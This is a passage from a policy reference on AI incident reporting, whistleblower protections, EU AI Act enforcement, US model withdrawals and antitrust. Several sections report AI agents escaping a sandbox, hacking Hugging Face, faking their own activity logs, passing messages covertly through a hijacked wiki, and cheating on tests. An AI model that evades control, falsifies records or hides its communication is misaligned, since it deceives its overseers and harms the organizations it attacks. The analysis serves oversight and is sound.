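| California's attorney general | Details from September onward | An investigation, then a subpoena on 30 September |

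Foo reports the Commission official's account in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If the account is right, OpenAI told the Commission about the hack before it told the public in its home state. The Commission was about to gain the power to fine AI developers, starting on 2 August, which may have encouraged OpenAI to report the hack.

The public learned more on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. But OpenAI had set the limits of the outside investigation. Mission Local reports that the researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. That period ended six days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how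 well it had investigated the incident.

The attorney general's subpoena power seems to have produced more. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed roughly a third of the incidents. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been open about its investigation.

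OpenAI has a point about being singled out, because voluntary reporting draws investigators to companies that admit to incidents and may spare those that stay quiet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed nothing similar, but that this did not prove they had had no incidents. Meta disclosed a breakout of its own within about two weeks.

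### Why SB 53 did not apply

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a state assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The most detailed legal analysis comes from Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody had died or suffered injury, and nobody had stolen OpenAI's weights, so only the clause on deception could apply. It sets three tests, and the hack would have to pass all of them:

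1. The model deceived its own developer. In July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every means available.
2. The deception happened outside a test designed to produce it. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena think the hack arguably passes. KQED reads the law more strictly and says it excludes this kind of evaluation.
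3. The incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest to satisfy, because the hack did little damage compared with the 50 casualties or $1 billion in the law's definition.

The argument for a report became stronger after the hearing. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. The agents had also evaded their developer's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack. Both can count towards a catastrophic risk, though the agents did them on a much smaller scale. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". A court could still agree with OES, but the answer is less obvious than Snow's testimony suggested.

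Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a developer often can't know whether a model was deceptive, or what risk it revealed, until somebody has investigated. The law therefore requires a company to report an incident only after it has established both. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

The final amendments to SB 53 narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the hack. He also told KQED that SB 53 is still a strong law. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", and in September the governor ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan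 said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company would count only conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information as serious incidents. This definition would cover the Hugging Face hack. It probably would not cover what the internal team saw in May, when the agents had reached the internet but had not yet broken into Hugging Face, even though a report then could have done the most good.

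### Europe's duty to report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, classed as posing "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Another OpenAI case was an early test of these rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how the company's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to each other, writing about 18,000 posts over two months. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had learned of it, and later filed a report with the Commission. The Commission has not said when it received the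 report, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the "undue delay" standard.

The code also sets no clear deadline for reporting the wiki case, since the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. The same is true in the EU whenever a model does something nobody intended without obvious damage, and California law may not require a report at all.

Another gap in the EU rules is that their duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market, whereas California's SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack was never meant for release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and its agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, so the argument that the main model was unreleased can't settle the whole case.

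### Who can speak up

California already protected employees who report a violation of the law to the government or to their managers. That protection now covers reports of SB 53 violations, so any employee of a frontier developer can tell the attorney general that the company has hidden a critical safety incident or broken its own safety framework. The employee is protected even if the report turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe it.

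SB 53 also lets "covered employees" report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Covered employees are those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this definition might include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide which.

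Suppose an engineer had seen the agents' messages in late May and wanted to tell the attorney general. If the messages were not a critical safety incident, OpenAI broke no law by not disclosing them. To be protected, the engineer would then need to point to another violation or have made an honest and reasonable mistake about the law. Otherwise, the engineer would have to be a covered employee with reason to fear a catastrophe as the law defines it. By narrowing what companies have to report, the legislature also narrowed what their employees can safely reveal. The act does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist instead.

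A contractor who saw the same messages would have no protection under SB 53. The bill covered contractors until the late amendments removed them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that they also weakened other safeguards critics had wanted. The loss of contractor coverage is serious because AI companies often use contractors to attack their models and evaluate their safety, as LawAI notes. The act doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation either.

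Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, with monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and quarterly updates to the board. The channel may prove more useful than the right to go to the state. In OpenAI's account, some people at the company saw the messages in May, but the information did not reach the colleagues who handled the security problem in July.

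The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000. That is 0.002% of a year's sales for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with $500 million in revenue, so *F* in the deterrence formula is close to zero. A lawsuit by the worker could cost the company much more, and SB 53 shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. But the worker has to lose a job first and then find the money and patience to sue.

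OpenAI's former exit agreements show how a company can keep people quiet without firing them. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported this, OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back vested shares, but the threat alone could discourage criticism.

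In Europe, the AI Office has its own reporting tool, which lets people send information anonymously. Fortune (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors. It also covers relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. Someone who works in San Francisco can use the tool too, but European law probably can't protect them much if their employer finds out.

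The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report security flaws or public dangers. The bill lapses if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Existing federal law protects employees of public companies who report securities fraud, and it has covered Anthropic's staff since the company's shares began trading in November. That law helps a worker who can show that the company misled investors, but not one who only believes that a model is dangerous.

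### Should near misses count?

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

Two years later, American aviation had a confidential reporting system. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes the names and shares the lessons. NASA does not regulate airlines, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which does, agreed not to use the reports to punish people unless they involve accidents or crimes. Someone who reports an unintended violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Airlines still have a separate legal duty to report accidents and certain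 serious incidents.

In 2026, AI companies had a warning similar to United's. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic then announced that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. If OpenAI had shared what its team saw in May, Anthropic could have started looking two months earlier.

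The main argument for narrow definitions is that wide ones would produce too many reports. Models constantly misbehave in small ways. METR found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and an office that received a report of every attempt would soon stop reading them. Wide definitions may also discourage companies from looking for problems, since each discovery would create paperwork and perhaps a lawsuit. Arnold and Llerena want much wider reporting, but they suggest ways to limit these problems. Companies would report most events in periodic, combined reports, urgent reports would start with a simple notice, and the law would set minimum requirements for testing so that no company benefits from testing less.

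The objection that there would be too many reports is weaker for escapes than for cheating. If ten companies each had 80 incidents like those alleged in the California complaint, OES would receive 800 short reports. NASA receives roughly 100,000 a year. A state could require a brief report whenever a model gains access to an outside system without its developer's authorization, even if no one can prove deception or harm. This rule would cover the Hugging Face hack and probably the German wiki, but not the model that fakes a screenshot to pass a test.

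Aviation's promise not to punish people who report incidents is harder to copy. It protects individual pilots, who are on the plane when something goes wrong and so have a strong reason to want others to learn from it. An AI company that could escape all penalties by filing a report would have less reason to prevent the next incident. A more limited promise might work. A company that reported an incident promptly and honestly would not be fined for the incident itself, but could still be fined for ignoring earlier warnings or misleading the public.

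A reporting duty also depends on somebody noticing the incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the agents on the German wiki. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly will have less to report. OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models in training would help, if the state could check that the monitoring works.

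## Regulators with power to inspect, fine and withdraw models

California's Office of Emergency Services can read an AI company's incident report, but it has no clear power to make the company change anything. A stronger regulator could demand the facts behind the report, run its own tests on the model, order changes and take it off the market. The European Union has had a regulator with those powers since August 2026. The United States has no such regulator, but its government made a company withdraw two models in June 2026.

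### Supervision and licensing

Under supervision, a company can release a product without permission, but a regulator may demand information and order changes while the product is on sale. Licensing requires the company to get permission before release.

A carmaker, for example, needs official approval before it can sell a new type of car in the European Union. In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that a car meets federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it does not. Banks face both systems, since they need a licence to open and then answer to supervisors for as long as they operate.

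Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company and keeps the product off the market while the regulator decides. Under supervision, the product usually stays on sale until the regulator finds and proves a problem.

Licensing also raises *p*, the chance of punishment in the deterrence formula, because anyone can see that a company has released a model without a licence. A supervisor, by contrast, may need inside access and a lot of time to discover that a company's risk assessment was careless.

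Licensing delays safe models along with dangerous ones, and the people who would have benefited from the safe ones rarely know what they missed. It can also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford the paperwork more easily than newcomers. When Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models, some critics suspected he wanted that protection. A regulator that can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one will either delay them all or approve whatever it receives, and companies can then advertise the approval.

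The EU's AI Act relies on supervision for general-purpose models. OpenAI, for example, doesn't need the EU's permission to release a model in Europe, but it has to answer regulators' questions about the model afterwards.

### From a letter to a fine

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The providers' duties had begun a year earlier, but nobody could yet punish a company for ignoring them. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

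The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the powers in *Article 91* (information), *Article 92* (evaluations), *Article 93* (corrective measures) and *Article 101* (fines). The table lists them in the order the AI Office would normally use them.

| Step | What the Commission can do | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Nothing, though the AI Office may talk to the company informally |
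| Evaluation | Test the model, or appoint outside experts to test it | Consultation with the member states' AI Board, and either inadequate information or a possible systemic risk |
| Corrective measures | Tell the company to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For added safeguards, an evaluation that raised serious concern about a systemic risk |
| Fine | Take up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Preliminary findings, and a chance for the company to reply |

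**Information requests.** The Commission's request must state its purpose, the information the company has to supply, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. The company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission could therefore fine a company for hiding a problem without proving the problem itself.

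*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules for evaluations. The European Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and the same access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which matters because a company that could watch the tests might adjust the model to pass them. This access is closer to the third of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels than to the lowest, which involves a few weeks of outside testing.

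The Commission also chooses the experts, whereas plants in Gujarat's old system chose their own auditors. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any ownership or staff the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. These links don't automatically disqualify an expert. So few people outside the companies can do this work that a strict ban might leave almost nobody to appoint.

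Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but a company that refuses can be fined, so the requests are closer to orders. A company can also offer to add safeguards, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The company could then no longer drop the promise when it became inconvenient, as it can under a voluntary safety framework.

Withdrawal works best on a model that runs on the company's own servers. If the company has published the weights, anyone may have downloaded a copy, and an order to the company won't remove those copies.

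In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. This is the closest the European system comes to stopping a release in advance. However, a company might challenge the power in court, because none of the four articles mentions interim measures.

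The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the end of the violation to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the five years, normally up to a total of ten.

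### What a 3% fine would deter

For a company with €60 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is 3% of that, or €1.8 billion. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover, for which 3% would be less.

Suppose this company can release a model two months earlier by skipping a risk assessment that the Act requires, and each month is worth €150 million in extra profit. Its gain *G* is then €300 million. The chance of punishment needed to deter it depends on how much of the maximum fine the Commission is willing to impose.

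| Fine | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|
| €1.8 billion, the maximum | More than 1 in 6 |
| €600 million, a third of the maximum | More than 1 in 2 |
| €120 million, the fine on X under the Digital Services Act | No chance is high enough, because the fine is smaller than the gain |

The maximum is about 1,800 times the $1 million that California can seek for a single violation of SB 53, counting one euro as one dollar, and a little more at current exchange rates. It could deter a very large company, but only if the company expects the Commission to impose a fine close to that amount. The Act requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate and to consider the violation's seriousness and duration, so a first offender could reasonably expect to pay less.

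The limit also depends on turnover in the previous financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If this company's turnover had been €20 billion a year earlier, its maximum fine would be €600 million.

Withdrawal could cost more than any fine. If the company earns a fifth of its turnover, or €1 billion a month, in the EU, two months off that market could cost it €2 billion in sales. It would also lose the benefit of releasing the model early. Not all of those sales would be profit, but withdrawal looks like the stronger threat on these assumptions.

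A threat to withdraw a model is hard to make believable. Marciniak's point about dependence applies to regulators because the more European hospitals and ministries rely on a model, the more people besides its maker would suffer if the Commission withdrew it, and the company would know this.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models. The Chinese business site Huxiu dates them to 29 August in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), but that is too late, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

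The European Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some developers received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

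In October the Commission turned to the summer's hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The power to compel an answer was therefore of some use even against companies that said they were cooperating.

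In November the Commission followed up by asking the two companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Four months after gaining its new powers, the AI Office had used the mildest of them on these two companies several times and had not used any of its other new powers.

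Four months is not long for a case of this kind, given that the Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act. At that speed, a case against OpenAI that opened in January 2027 would end in January 2029. By then the company would probably have replaced the models involved several times, although a fine could still affect how it tests their successors.

The Commission may also lack authority over the hacks, because they happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in research or development (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Stanciuc reports that the Commission could still treat the hacks as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though legal experts have questioned this reading.

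If the companies win that argument, the AI Office will have no power over a dangerous model until it goes on sale in Europe. Interim measures might not help much either, because they require some evidence that the company has broken the Act, which is hard to find if its duties for that model haven't begun. A licensing system would avoid this problem for releases, because the company would have to get permission first. But it might not prevent an accident during testing unless the company also needed a licence to train or test the model.

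The AI Office also has to judge companies by standards that the companies partly write themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. A developer might send the AI Office a long, accurate report on 20 tests without explaining why it didn't run a 21st. The paper proposes a public list of such choices. Developers would have to explain each choice but could still make it as they liked. This would make companies' reports easier to compare, although a developer could give a plausible reason for almost any choice.

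An evaluation would let the AI Office choose the tests itself. In November, several civil-society groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders asking for the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and the withdrawal of models. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify figures such as the computing power a company used. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies, much as California's AB 1 would do with embedded evaluators.

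### Too few people

Verification takes staff, and the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the new powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The two figures may count people differently, but the difference is so small that it hardly matters. The 38 additional people that Fortune reported would roughly double the unit.

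If a thorough evaluation takes six people half a year, the unit's 36 staff could complete 12 a year if they did nothing else. Several of the leading developers each release more than one major model a year. The staff also have to read the answers to information requests, study incident reports and prepare cases against companies with far larger legal departments. The implementing regulation lets the Commission hire outside experts, and a panel of 60 independent scientists advises it, but the unit's staff still have to understand the experts' findings and decide how to act on them.

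As well as overseeing models, the AI Office enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

National authorities are responsible for most other AI systems, and many governments set them up late. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to notify the Commission of a single point of contact for supervising AI systems. Only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission. Even so, a company or a job applicant with a complaint might not have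 known where to send it.

### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

National authorities were supposed to start enforcing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect less than a week earlier, postponed the rules. They cover uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, where a bad automated decision can do someone lasting harm.

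| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that companies could not prepare properly. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to meet the Act's broad requirements, such as a suitable level of accuracy. The Commission's own guidance and many of the national authorities were also late. The Commission expected that starting the duties anyway would raise companies' costs and create considerable uncertainty. It first wanted the start date to depend on when the standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The final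 law makes those deadlines the fixed start dates.

The argument about standards is reasonable, because a small maker of hiring software might spend heavily on one interpretation of "accuracy" and then find that the official standard required something else. The argument about authorities is more awkward, because governments missed a deadline and companies got extra time as a result. If that becomes a pattern, a government that wants weak enforcement at home can get it by acting slowly.

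The delay will also have effects after 2027, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Vendors therefore have an extra 16 months to sell systems that may never have to meet the rules. In 2029, an applicant rejected by one of these systems could have less protection than an applicant rejected by a newer one.

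The postponement doesn't affect the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. OpenAI must answer the AI Office's questions now, but most duties for an employer that uses a model to rank job applicants don't begin until December 2027.

### Washington's voluntary framework

The United States, by contrast, has acted without a new law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

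On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. But a model on the internet has foreign users from its first day, so a government that controls its export can also control its release. Anthropic was able to restore both models on 1 July.

OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without an order. It was formally free to refuse, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its two best products will think carefully before refusing.

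Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, from October 2026, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. Two cases are little evidence of a system, and one looks more like a recall, since the models were already on the market. The description still seems right in one important respect, because companies need the government's permission to release a model if they believe it would otherwise be withdrawn, even if the executive order uses a different term.

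The threat is also large by the deterrence formula. Nineteen days is 5.2% of a year, so a company that relied on the withdrawn models for more than about 58% of its sales would lose more revenue in that time than the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover. The American government also did not need preliminary findings before acting, whereas the Commission was still reading replies more than three months after its first requests.

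In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not publish details of the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a model has to do to pass, who judges it or whether every developer faces the same test. Thirty days is also short. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme it is enough for a limited assessment, which would probably miss anything the company had set out to hide.

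### Who should be able to stop a release

The main objection to the American arrangement is that it moves concentrated power from companies to the government without reducing it. A handful of officials can decide which models hundreds of millions of people may use. At least until the next election, those people have no more influence over the officials' decisions than they had over Anthropic's.

This power is open to abuse. An administration could hold back the model of a company that had criticised it, or hurry through the model of one that had supported it, and cite national security in both cases. Even if this has never happened, a company that fears it will avoid disagreeing with the government in public. Under Bovens's definition, the officials are now actors who should have to explain themselves to a forum, but it isn't clear which forum could make them do so.

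Courts have limited power to review the Commerce Department's decisions on export controls. The main law behind those controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary judicial review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution, but it generally can't ask a judge to decide whether the decision was reasonable, the question that would matter most to a company with a safe model.

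Defenders of a power to stop releases reply that somebody has to have it. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and a fine does little good after a model has helped someone cause a catastrophe. Companies are poorly placed to hold the power because each fears that a more careless competitor will overtake it if it waits. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it dropped its promise to pause training. Defenders would rather have elected officials decide imperfectly than leave the decision to the company most eager to release.

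The reply is a convincing argument for having the power, but a much weaker one for using it without published rules. The government may have good reason to hide its test questions on biological weapons, for example, because a developer could train a model to pass them and a terrorist could learn from them. Those reasons don't explain why it should also hide who makes the decision, how long a review can take or how a company can appeal.

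The strongest practical argument for discretion is speed. If a model can break into hospital computers, 21 days to comment on preliminary findings is far too long. But a government can act first and justify itself later, and the EU's rules on interim measures already allow that in urgent cases. An American law could let officials block a model for two weeks, say, but require them to give written reasons and persuade a judge before extending the order.

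Such a hearing could be held even if the evidence had to stay secret. When the AI Office brings a case, the Commission can let a few named outside lawyers and technical experts see confidential documents under strict conditions, without showing them to the company. American courts have procedures for classified evidence, which a judge could use to test the government's reasons without publishing anything dangerous. The hearing would have to come within weeks, before a newer model made the blocked one obsolete.

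## Antitrust cases against dominant firms

Customers can discipline a company without a regulator's help if they can switch to a competitor. Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, is meant to preserve that choice. It bans price-fixing between rivals, lets governments block some mergers, and prohibits dominant companies from shutting out competitors. An American court can order a dominant company to sell part of its business. The European Commission can fine such a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, compared with 3% under the AI Act.

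### What a case has to prove

In the United States, monopolisation violates Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890. The European Union's equivalent, Article 102 of its main treaty, forbids the abuse of a dominant position. Under either law, a government that accuses a company of excluding its rivals has to prove three things:

1. There is a defined market, made up of the products that customers treat as substitutes in a given area.
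2. The company has market power in it, so it could, for example, raise prices without losing too much business.
3. The company gained, kept or used that power by conduct that shuts rivals out, and not simply by being better than they are.

To define a market, economists imagine that one company owns every product in it and ask whether that company could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If so many chatbot subscribers would switch to search engines that the increase would be unprofitable, the market has to include search engines. The test is awkward for AI because many chatbots are free, so economists have to ask about a drop in quality instead, such as more adverts.

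Size alone doesn't violate US or European antitrust law. A company can lawfully win 90% of a market by building the best product, and in the United States it may then charge whatever it likes. European law is a little stricter because it also prohibits a dominant company from imposing unfair prices on its customers.

Antitrust law therefore covers only part of what this reference calls concentrated power. A developer could decide alone what hundreds of millions of people may ask a chatbot about, and no antitrust authority could object unless the developer had also excluded rivals.

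### Prices or political power

Whether that is a flaw in the law depends on what antitrust is for. Senator John Sherman defended the 1890 act in political terms, telling the Senate that a country that would not "endure a king as a political power" should not endure one over the goods people need. Louis Brandeis, who joined the Supreme Court in 1916, thought that giant companies threatened democracy as well as their competitors.

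Robert Bork, then a law professor, rejected this tradition in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He argued that the only proper aim of antitrust is consumer welfare, which in practice mostly means prices, output and quality. The Supreme Court adopted the phrase the following year, and American courts have largely followed Bork's approach since. Herbert Hovenkamp, co-author of the leading antitrust treatise, is among its best-known defenders.

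Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025, and the law professor Tim Wu have led a revival of Brandeis's view. Khan became known for a 2017 article arguing that Amazon's low prices hid the harm its dominance could do.

Suppose a free chatbot improves every month, and a third of the country relies on it for political news. Bork would see customers getting a good deal, while Brandeis would be concerned that a private company had more influence over an election than any newspaper has had.

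Brandeis's aim is much closer to accountability, but it is hard to turn into a rule. A judge can estimate whether a price is too high, but nobody has a good measure of how much political influence is too much. An official who could break up companies for having too much influence could also threaten those that criticise the government. Courts mostly apply the narrower test, so antitrust limits a company's political power only as a side effect of protecting competition.

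### How the choice of market changes the answer

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the usual measure of how concentrated a market is. It adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares in per cent:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, a market with one company scores 10,000 and a market with 100 companies of equal size scores 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

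Suppose four companies' chatbots answer 100 million questions a day between them. Assistants built into other software, such as word processors, answer another 100 million, split equally among ten other companies. Search engines answer 300 million, with company B's engine answering 270 million and a small rival the rest. The table gives each company's share, in per cent, under three definitions of the market.

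| Company | Chatbots only | Chatbots and built-in assistants | Chatbots and search engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| B | 25 | 12.5 | 73.75 |
| C | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Others | None | Ten with 5 each | One with 7.5 |
| **HHI** | **3,450** | **1,113** | **5,672** |

Under the first definition, company A leads a highly concentrated market. Under the second, no company looks dominant. Under the third, the market is even more concentrated than under the first, and company B is the main concern. Lawyers fight hard over market definition because it can change these conclusions even when every company's number of users stays the same.

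Even when the market's definition is agreed, the index can mislead, because it measures concentration at one moment and a market's leader can change within a year. In March 2025 Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI over 200 million, Gemini 140 million, and three smaller chatbots 155 million combined. These figures, which give ChatGPT about 71% of the queries and an HHI of roughly 5,250, appear in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September, which set the remedies in the government's case against Google's search business. The judge, Amit Mehta, nevertheless found generative AI "highly competitive", because new companies kept entering and no model stayed ahead for long.

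### How concentrated is AI?

Much of the disagreement about concentration in AI comes from people looking at different parts of the industry. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* examines the industry layer by layer.

| Layer | What the brief reports | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023 | Everyone depends on very few suppliers |
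| Cloud computing | Three providers had 74% of the world market in 2023 | Providers favour their own AI products |
| Models | Developers of language models rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026 | Early leaders learn faster and stay ahead |
| Applications | Users find it costly to switch, and popular products attract more users | Default settings and bundles lock people in |

Models are the layer with the most evidence of competition. The OECD found that the quality-adjusted price of using a language model fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers offering the best quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually held such a position for only a few months. Bills don't always fall with the price per word, because AI agents use far more words to finish a task. According to the brief, the risks will probably grow despite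 this competition, because a few companies control the chips and data centres that every developer needs.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the online companion to the *Minnesota Law Review*, take the more optimistic side. In a natural monopoly, one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. If *C* is the cost of producing a given quantity, then

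*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

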